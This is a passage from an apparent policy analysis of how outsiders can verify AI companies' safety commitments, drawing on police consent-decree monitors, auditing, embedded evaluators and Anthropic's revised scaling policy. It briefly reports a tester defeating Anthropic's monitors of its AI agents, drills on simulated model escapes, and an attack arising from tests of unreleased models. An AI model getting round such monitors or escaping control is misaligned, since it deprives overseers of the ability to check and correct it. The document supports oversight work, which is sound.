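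The evidence on resources is also incomplete. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, but the agreement governing this support is not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description fits poorly with a nonprofit that is supposed to supervise the company's safety decisions.

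Other evidence favours OpenAI. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the same trial that the committee had formally asked for two delays to model releases, that its requests for information had delayed other releases, and that nobody had resisted. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. If the testimony is accurate, the committee has real power over releases, but the attack came from tests of unreleased models.

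OpenAI has since met one of the terms that the coalition left open. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reported that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors had to have no seat on the company's board. Kolter already met this condition, and on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed a second such director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, said that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement "but not the intent", since the other nine directors sit on both boards. An assessor should still count this term as kept, because the attorneys general could have asked for a more independent board but agreed to two directors.

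A dispute over OpenAI's Astra model shows why a failure that looks minor can matter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that this required stronger safeguards. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for that level to its Preparedness Framework before any model reached it, and had not done so. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. Updating a document late is often trivial, but here the missing part was the list of protections for the most dangerous models.

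California Attorney General Bonta sued both the company and the nonprofit in November. The complaint's title page lists no claim for breach of the 2025 agreement. If the two sides settle, California could ask for a consent decree, which the court could enforce through contempt. The Los Angeles case suggests that the decree should specify how to measure each critical duty and forbid OpenAI from substituting its own measure. The Alabama case suggests that OpenAI should have to prove compliance with each of the decree's purposes separately before supervision ends. The judge would also need someone with the time and skill to check the facts. The Los Angeles court had a special master for this until he resigned and the judge declined to replace him.

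## Getting the evidence: monitors, auditors and access

Judges have no time to read hundreds of police files, so almost every consent decree with an American police force provides for an independent monitor. The monitor works for the court, checks what the police do and reports to the judge. *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees*, a guide by Barge, Friedman and McGough funded by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, explains the job. An assessor of an AI company has to do similar work, because the best evidence of good or bad faith is in the company's files.

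### A monitor's work, step by step

A police decree can contain hundreds of requirements. The monitor first turns them into a plan, usually for one year, that gives each task a deadline and names who must do it. For a new rule on the use of force, the department has to write a policy, train its officers, put the policy into effect and then show that officers follow it. It has to take all these steps even if the decree's paragraph mentions only writing the policy.

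Before the team reads any files, the monitor writes down how to test each requirement and asks both sides for comments. This could prevent arguments like the one over how to measure crowding on the Los Angeles buses. Barge and colleagues warn that a monitor who relies on general impressions cannot show how they reached a verdict, while one who applies a rigid pass mark may approve a department whose few failures were deadly.

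The team then asks for raw data and complete files, including video and interview transcripts, because a department's own summary may leave out the most important details. Team members also interview people and visit police buildings. Some checks need only a yes or no, such as whether complaint forms are available in the right languages, while others need judgment, such as whether an investigator looked hard enough for witnesses.

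Two reviewers could easily judge the same investigation differently, so they all fill in the same form, which defines each grade. On one five-point scale, a misconduct investigation is "adequate" if its flaws did not materially affect its quality, but only "fair" if they did. The reviewers first grade a few trial cases and compare their answers.

A police department can follow every procedure and still treat people badly, so monitors also measure outcomes. For example, they may calculate how often officers find a weapon when they search someone. Similarly, a monitor at an AI company could check that the company installed a model's safeguards and also have experts try to get past them.

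Next, the monitor grades each requirement. In Baltimore, the monitoring team usually accepts a compliance rate of 95% or more and usually rejects one below 85%. It can depart from either rule after considering how serious the failures were, whether the department caught them itself and whether its record is improving. Finally, the monitor shows both sides a draft so they can point out errors, then publishes a report that explains the reasoning.

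This process is slow. A review of one calendar year may come out almost two years after the earliest events it covers. A monitor of an AI company would have to report urgent problems during the review, as some police monitors do.

If a framework promises that staff will monitor AI agents during internal tests, an assessor could list every test from the records of computing use, check that each has a monitoring log, and see whether anyone responded to the alerts. The list should not come from the safety team's own folder, which might omit tests that nobody monitored. The assessor could then watch staff handle a simulated escape.

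### What a sample can prove

Monitors usually read a random sample of the records. If a police department completed 500 misconduct investigations, the monitor would have to read 218 to estimate the share that met the standard to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The required sample grows much more slowly than the total, so 377 records would be enough for 20,000 investigations.

An assessor who only wants to know whether a company complies at least 95% of the time can read fewer records, provided that none of them shows a failure. If the true rate were 95%, the chance of drawing 59 clean records in a row would be 0.95 to the power 59, or just under 5%, so 59 clean records support 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%. Allowing for one failure raises the sample to 93 records. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 clean records.

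AI companies release too few models for this method to show much about how they handle releases. If an assessor treated 12 releases as a random sample and found no faults, the lowest compliance rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence would be about 78% (the twelfth root of 0.05). A company that mishandled 22% of its releases would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 12 without a fault.

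Even 78% is too high, because models differ and companies change their procedures between releases. An assessor who examined all 12 releases would know what happened in them, but could not be confident about the next one. Studying each release in depth is therefore better. Assessors can establish when each result arrived and who saw it, interview the people who made the decision, and repeat some of the tests.

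Sampling is more useful within a release, which may produce thousands of test logs, but a simple random sample can miss the most important ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 tests involved agents skilled at hacking. A random sample of 59 logs would miss all 20 about 89% of the time. Police monitors avoid this problem by grouping incidents by seriousness and sampling each group separately. An assessor could read all 20 logs from the agents skilled at hacking and a sample of the rest.

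### Who pays the monitor

Cities pay for their monitors, and critics argue that a monitor who bills by the hour has a reason to keep finding problems. Barge and colleagues attribute some of this concern to confusion about what monitors do. But Barge has worked as a police monitor, and hourly billing does create this incentive.

The guide describes several safeguards. A judge usually approves each bill and pays it from an account that the city funds. Some decrees cap the monitor's yearly fees or set a flat rate, and some monitors do part of the work for free. Monitors should avoid conflicts of interest, such as earlier work for the same police department. Caps and flat rates limit what a monitor can earn in a year, but none of these safeguards stops the job from lasting too long. A judge could address that by appointing the monitor for a fixed term and making them compete for the next one.

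An auditor whom the company chooses has the opposite incentive, because a harsh report may lose them the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

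A regulator could similarly choose the auditors itself and pay them from a fund that AI companies are required to pay into. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can assess the most advanced models. But the regulator could still set the fees and have a second team repeat some of the auditors' work.

### Facebook's clean reports

An outside assessment can miss important problems, as Facebook's case shows. A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have an independent professional assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, whose report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that the company's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

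In December 2015, during those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It later estimated that the data came from up to 87 million people. The developer had collected most of the data before the two years began, so PwC could not have prevented the leak. But the leak raised serious doubts about whether Facebook's controls over apps worked.

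An assessor could rely heavily on what the company said about its own controls, a weakness the lawyer Megan Gray (2018) pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*. The FTC later alleged that Facebook did not screen developers before giving them users' data and only required them to accept its terms. An auditor could have confirmed that every developer had accepted the terms without learning what any of them did with the data.

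In 2019, Facebook agreed to the $5 billion penalty and a stricter order, without admitting the allegations. Assessors must now gather their own facts and run their own tests, and may not rely primarily on statements from Facebook's managers. The FTC can approve or remove assessors, and Facebook may not mislead them.

An auditor of an AI company could easily repeat PwC's mistake. If a framework lists "review by the safety committee" as a safeguard, the auditor could confirm from the minutes that every review took place. To learn whether the reviews protected anyone, the auditor would have to read what the committee saw and compare it with the original test results.

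### What outsiders can learn from public material

Researchers without access to a company can still check what it publishes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the 16 companies that signed a set of eight safety commitments in 2023 and 2024. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

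The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for that area as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.

A low score does not show that a company broke its promise. A company may protect its weights well and say little about how, because the details could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish information, so a company could keep the other seven without leaving any public evidence.

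High scores can also mislead. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, partly because those that made no such models automatically got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although encryption on its services prevents the detection of some child abuse.

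Public material is therefore most useful for finding gaps and contradictions that an assessor can ask the company about. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them. For instance, a company that promised to protect its weights could agree to let a named security firm test its defences each year and publish the date and overall result.

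### Audits required by law

AI companies mostly hedge their promises of outside scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic and Google promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". The European Union's Code of Practice is firmer and requires companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

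Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance". Testing a model wouldn't establish compliance, because a model can be safe or dangerous whether or not the company followed its framework. The audit's main weakness is that the developer hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

Homewood and colleagues (2025) considered how such audits could work in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They identified six choices:

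- who conducts the review
- what information the reviewer can use
- how the reviewer judges compliance
- what the public learns about the results
- how the findings affect the company's decisions
- when the reviews take place

For each choice, they described a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, so a company could start small. They also acknowledged the drawbacks, which include expense, the risk of leaks and possible damage to the company's reputation. The information a reviewer can use probably matters most, because a reviewer who can read only the documents the company selects will struggle to find a step those documents omit.

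California has started to organise the supply of auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A state report published with that announcement on 18 November recommended making independent testing and verification compulsory throughout a model's training, development and use, which would require legislation.

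In the meantime, California's SB 53 depends on companies to disclose evidence and on public bodies to check it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support this approach in *Trust but Verify* and argue that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation, because companies hold much of the expertise. By the time they published, one member of the group behind the report had joined Anthropic and an adviser had joined OpenAI. Such moves are legitimate, but they show how hard it may be to find experts with no ties to the companies.

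Two other sources of evidence do not depend on a company's cooperation. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities. The Attorney General can also issue subpoenas, although California alleges that OpenAI did not fully answer the state's subpoenas.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely. OpenAI, for example, has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not whether staff monitored it properly inside the company.

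In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Charnock and colleagues date the first to March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, which suggests that even a small team can learn a lot from inside.

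The second followed the attack on Hugging Face, when staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to read in the time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their work was useful as an investigation of one incident but fell well short of an audit.

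In October 2026, Anthropic began a longer arrangement with METR. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff would work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), written for a Ukrainian technology site, reported that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

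The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Police monitor | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Raw records, staff and buildings | Offices, laptops and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Whatever falls within the scope each assessor agreed with OpenAI |
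| Can the organisation stop a report? | No, though it can comment on a draft and go to the judge | No | No, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | The judge settles disputes over confidential material | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories, and METR can comment on it | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Who publishes? | The monitor, through the court | METR | Each assessor |

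METR's terms at Anthropic are better for the public than OpenAI's in one important respect, because METR can tell readers that it objects to a redaction without revealing what the passage contained. A right to request delays could also matter a great deal, since a report on a model's safety is much less useful once the public is using the model. Regulators should set a short limit on any delay, with an exception for security flaws the company has not yet fixed.

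A police monitor's biggest advantage is a judge's backing. The newsletter writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that rules for accountants would treat some of these relationships as conflicts of interest.

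METR is less exposed to financial conflicts. It has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Conflicts can also involve a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so Goodfire, an assessor of OpenAI, has a financial link to one of OpenAI's main rivals.

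Companies also reasonably worry that evaluators may see trade secrets, and that thieves may find evaluators an easier target than the company. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public AI models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. They also recommend that a company grant evaluators' requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and explain any refusal. This resembles the rule in labour law that a company should be able to support its claims, and the explanations would leave a record for a regulator to examine.

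### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work in 2026 gives the best evidence so far of what access can achieve. METR first reviewed what Anthropic wrote in its February risk report about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence it considered, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's staff wrote most of that material, so METR still depended largely on what they chose to tell it.

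By the autumn, METR had access to internal data. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimating that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

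This does not prove bad faith. Anthropic's staff may have made an honest estimate in August that later evidence made outdated, or measured progress differently. To find out, an assessor would need the data staff had at the time, any earlier drafts of the report, and the reasons for changes between them. If managers had removed a higher estimate from a draft without a technical reason, that would be much stronger evidence of bad faith than the gap between the two organisations' figures.

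The finding mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and said it was not relying on its observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic could already have been planning the announcement.

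METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to be useful. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing a faster way to build powerful AI could increase the danger. The redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important point.

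A regulator could solve much of this problem by reading the redacted evidence in confidence and stating publicly whether it supports the conclusion. Under SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the documents they must publish, but they have to describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Lawmakers could extend that rule to outside assessments, so that the Attorney General could check a disputed redaction after the evaluators had left.

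## Judging changes to the commitment itself

An assessor with full access to a company's files can still only check its conduct against what the safety framework required at the time. Suppose a developer promises an independent review before every release, deletes that promise on Monday, and releases a model without one on Tuesday. The developer has complied with its framework on both days, even though the public has lost the protection of an independent review.

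Many changes to a commitment are sensible. A test may turn out to measure the wrong thing, for example, and a company that had to keep using it would waste its evaluators' time. Assessors need to distinguish changes that correct a commitment from changes that let the company escape it. In labour law, under *Katz*, an employer may not unilaterally change employment terms during negotiations, but an AI developer has nobody to negotiate with. Consent decrees are a better model, because judges often have to decide whether to release a party from a promise that has become hard to keep.

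### When a judge will change a decree

For much of the twentieth century, judges rarely agreed to loosen consent decrees. In *United States v. Swift* (1932), meatpackers wanted to loosen the 1920 decree that the Supreme Court later interpreted in *Armour*. The Court refused because they had not shown that new and unforeseen conditions had caused them a "grievous wrong".

The Court adopted a more flexible test in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Boston had agreed in 1979 to build a jail where everyone awaiting trial would have their own cell. A week later, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that making detainees share cells was not always unconstitutional. The number of detainees then grew faster than the officials had expected, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two people in each of 197 cells. The lower courts applied the 1932 test and said no. The Supreme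 Court told them to reconsider under a new test with two parts:

- The party that wants the change must show a significant change in facts or law. New facts can be enough if they make compliance much more burdensome, make the decree unworkable because of unforeseen obstacles, or make enforcement harmful to the public.
- The revision must be "suitably tailored" to what changed. A judge should not use the occasion to cut the decree down to the legal minimum.

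A party that expected the problem when it signed the decree will usually fail to get released from it. To succeed, it would have to show that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and should still be released.

*Horne v. Flores* (2009) loosened this test for public institutions. A federal judge had found that Arizona was failing pupils learning English, and later orders focused on how much the state spent on them. State officials asked for relief from those orders, arguing that they had improved teaching in other ways. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the lower courts should have asked whether Arizona was still breaking federal law, even if it had not increased spending as ordered. The majority worried that long-running orders let judges control state budgets and let officials bind their elected successors.

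Neither concern applies to a private company, so *Rufo* is the better guide to AI frameworks. But *Horne* suggests that an assessor could usefully ask whether the company now achieves the old rule's purpose by other means.

### What SB 53 asks for

California's SB 53 is much less demanding. The California Legislature's text requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, to publish the new version and a justification.

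| | Consent decree under *Rufo* | Framework under SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves the change? | A judge | The company |
| What must the company show? | A significant change in facts or law, and a revision suited to it | Nothing in advance, but it must publish a justification |
| When can the new rule apply? | After the judge approves it | Possibly before the public sees it |

The last row is uncertain because the statute does not specify which version binds the company between the change and its publication. The better reading is that the published version binds it, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with and publish a single framework, and the public could not check compliance with a version it had never seen. The 30-day period supports the opposite reading, since it seems to let the company change the rule before publishing the change.

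The law also sets no standard for a good justification, so "we no longer think this is necessary" might be enough. But the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk probably covers the justification. If a company wrote that it had dropped a test for being unreliable, but its emails showed that managers dropped it to meet a launch date, the Attorney General could sue over the false reason even though the change itself was lawful.

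### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. To comply with the law, however, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for the law. In announcing the framework, Anthropic said that the older policy would remain voluntary and might exceed or differ from legal requirements. It also praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

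Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause. The commitment was in the voluntary document, so SB 53 probably did not require the company even to justify the change.

Gallagher calls this a dual-track system, in which the detailed promises are voluntary and the binding document is vague. In her account, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. There is an innocent reason to have two documents, since SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage, while Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the term for dangers such as threats to human existence. But this difference in scope does not explain why the binding document contains weaker promises about the risks that both cover.

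OpenAI published a similar separate document in May 2026. An assessor should therefore first check which document contained the promise and whether the company ever moved it between the two.

### What version 3.0 replaced

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model needed level 3 and Anthropic could not provide it at once, the company would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

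An escape clause in a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, splits the old commitments in two. Anthropic still promises to keep its level 3 protections whatever its competitors do. The stronger safeguards for more dangerous models became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Neither condition would hold in the situation the company says it fears, a close race against one careless competitor.

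In exchange, Anthropic promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says that the company met one of these goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its models' safeguards.

### Anthropic's reasons

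Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, gives the fullest explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He blamed the old policy's design for the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Concluding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have meant a pause of several years, which he thought would do the public little good. He argued that the company would find it easier to report the risk honestly if it had not attached such a severe penalty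 to that conclusion.

An assessor should take that argument seriously and not dismiss it just because it also suits the company. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund came to accept much of it after first reacting negatively. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they warned that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might drop similar promises without adding the new reports.

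### Version 3.0 under the *Rufo* test

No court will apply *Rufo* to this policy, because Anthropic made the promise voluntarily and reserved the right to change it. But applying the test as an exercise shows which parts of the company's case are stronger.

Anthropic's best evidence of changed facts is that its tests gave ambiguous results. In May 2025 it adopted level 3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping to make weapons. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The designers of the original policy had expected a clearer line, which would also have helped them persuade governments to act. This looks like the kind of unforeseen obstacle that *Rufo* allows for.

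The argument about competitors is much weaker, because Anthropic had anticipated the problem. METR discussed the problem when it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the escape clause in version 2.2 dealt with it directly. In version 3.0, Anthropic conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky did not rely on new facts either. He said that the lack of regulation was not new and that the main reason for the rewrite was to fix design flaws.

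The difficulty of the highest requirements was not new either. Anthropic quoted a RAND report's finding that the strictest of its five security levels was "currently not possible". But that report dates from 2024, and Anthropic had already cited it in version 2.2, where it also called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The next standard in the old policy corresponded to RAND's fourth level, according to Williams and Freund, so the finding about the fifth did not show that the next step was impossible.

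Anthropic could still argue that enforcing the old promise would harm the public, because if it paused alone, less careful companies would lead the field and it would lose its ability to do safety research. *Rufo* permits this kind of argument, but a judge would want evidence from someone who did not profit from the answer. The critics' strongest reply is that a pause might have alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts this because outsiders might see a pause based on ambiguous evidence as a false alarm, but neither side can prove its prediction.

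The revision also has to fit the change in circumstances. In Anthropic's favour, it kept every existing safeguard and added reports covering some unreleased models. In *Rufo*, the Supreme Court also rejected the idea that single cells were too central to the decree to change, so the importance of the pause would not by itself be a reason to forbid changing it.

However, ambiguous tests are a reason to change how the company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, but a poor reason to drop what it must do afterwards. Anthropic could have addressed the problem of competitors by keeping the escape clause and using it if needed. Karnofsky answers that staff would then have had two incompatible plans, and that invoking the clause under pressure would have taught other companies that such promises can be dropped once they become inconvenient. Williams and Freund suggested smaller commitments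 that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

Anthropic would probably have won permission to rewrite its thresholds but not to remove the general commitment to pause. It would do no better under *Horne*, because it does not claim to have contained the future risks by other means.

Failing this test does not prove bad faith. Anthropic explained the change at length, made it before its models had reached the highest thresholds, and published some admissions that hurt its own case. But the timing of one part deserves more scrutiny. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make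 a documented case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the requirement in version 3.0. This may be a coincidence, since Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for much longer. Anthropic had also just published a report on similar risks for that model. Dated drafts would show when and why the company decided to remove the threshold.

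None of this involves the people who had relied on the promise. In *Rufo*, the inmates had lawyers who could oppose the sheriff. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Those people had no hearing before Anthropic's board approved the change.

### Small changes after a large one

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and Anthropic lists the changes in the latest of those versions.

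| Version | Main changes | Effect on the commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1, 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for AI speeding up AI research; states that Anthropic may pause when the policy does not require it | Rules out an earlier trigger; adds no duty to pause |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that advises on policy changes, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
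| 3.3, 26 May | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Depends on a comparison of the old and new wording |
| 3.4, 8 July | Narrows the research threshold; gives full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

The research threshold shows how a series of clarifications can change a commitment. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress. Version 3.1 specified overall progress, which would probably double later than productivity because researchers also need computing power. In version 3.4, the company went further and said it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress was steady or slowing,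 even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI.

Anthropic says it always meant the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which is hard to define. It declared in November that it had met the threshold even under the narrower wording, which is good evidence that it was not just avoiding that conclusion. An assessor should still compare the current version with both the original and the previous one, since several modest changes can add up to a large one.

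That same month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This weakens the claim that a company in a race cannot stop unless its competitors do, although holding back a release sets a company back less than halting development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable". The pause also shows that a company may voluntarily do what it has declined to promise, but it can end such a pause at any time without breaking a commitment.

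### Would enforcement teach companies to promise less?

The main objection to policing these changes strictly is that a developer with ambitious commitments would face suspicion whenever it corrected them. This would add to the incentive SB 53 already gives companies to promise little.

There is good evidence that companies promise less when they expect to be held to their promises. Karnofsky wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy at the start if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable. xAI removed its numerical limit on dishonesty within months of putting it in a legally binding framework, though it may have had other reasons. If Gallagher is right about Anthropic's compliance framework, even SB 53's modest penalties were enough to make the company leave its most detailed promises out of that framework.

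Ambitious promises can also do good without being strictly binding. Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because it gave dozens of busy people a shared public goal. He expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to keep motivating staff under the new policy. But he admits that the flexibility to do the right thing also allows a company to do nothing, and embarrassment works best on companies that care what safety researchers think of them.

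The most complete answer is to set minimum standards in law, so that a company gains nothing by promising less than the minimum. California moved towards this in November 2026, when its governor published recommendations that the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. The proposals, which still need legislation, would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

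Minimum standards would also address Anthropic's central complaint, that it could lose ground by pausing alone, because they could require its competitors to pause too. Anthropic accepts in its policy that outside governance of all leading developers would probably work best. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wanted mandatory national standards with a mechanism for pausing development. However, a state minimum would not bind developers beyond California's reach, and lawmakers could write the wrong test into a statute, since even the companies struggle to interpret their results. Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting, where an expert private body writes the standards and a government regulator oversees it.

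Regulators could also give companies credit for promising more than the minimum, much as federal sentencing rules reward effective compliance programmes. Suppose the law required companies to test each model, and one developer also promised an outside review. If the developer skipped the review but reported this promptly, the regulator could order the review without seeking a penalty. The regulator would reserve penalties for breaches of the legal minimum, concealment and repeated failures. The developer would then risk little by making the extra promise, and the public would still get the review.

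The law could bar a company from weakening its safety framework to excuse a release already under way. The framework in force when the company began its final safety tests would govern that model, and a weaker version would apply only to later models. The company could adopt stricter rules at once. If an old rule turned out to be dangerous or impossible to follow, the regulator could grant a written exception before the release.

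On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to a model's weights. Later that month, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic justified the change by reasoning that very few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. That may be correct, but Karnofsky has since written that protection against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available, which suggests that the company might have missed the original standard.

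Under the proposed rule, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for that model or persuade a regulator to grant an exception. The delay would rarely be a great burden for a company that releases several models a year, because any weaker rule it had good reason to adopt would apply to its next model.

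## A worked assessment: OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

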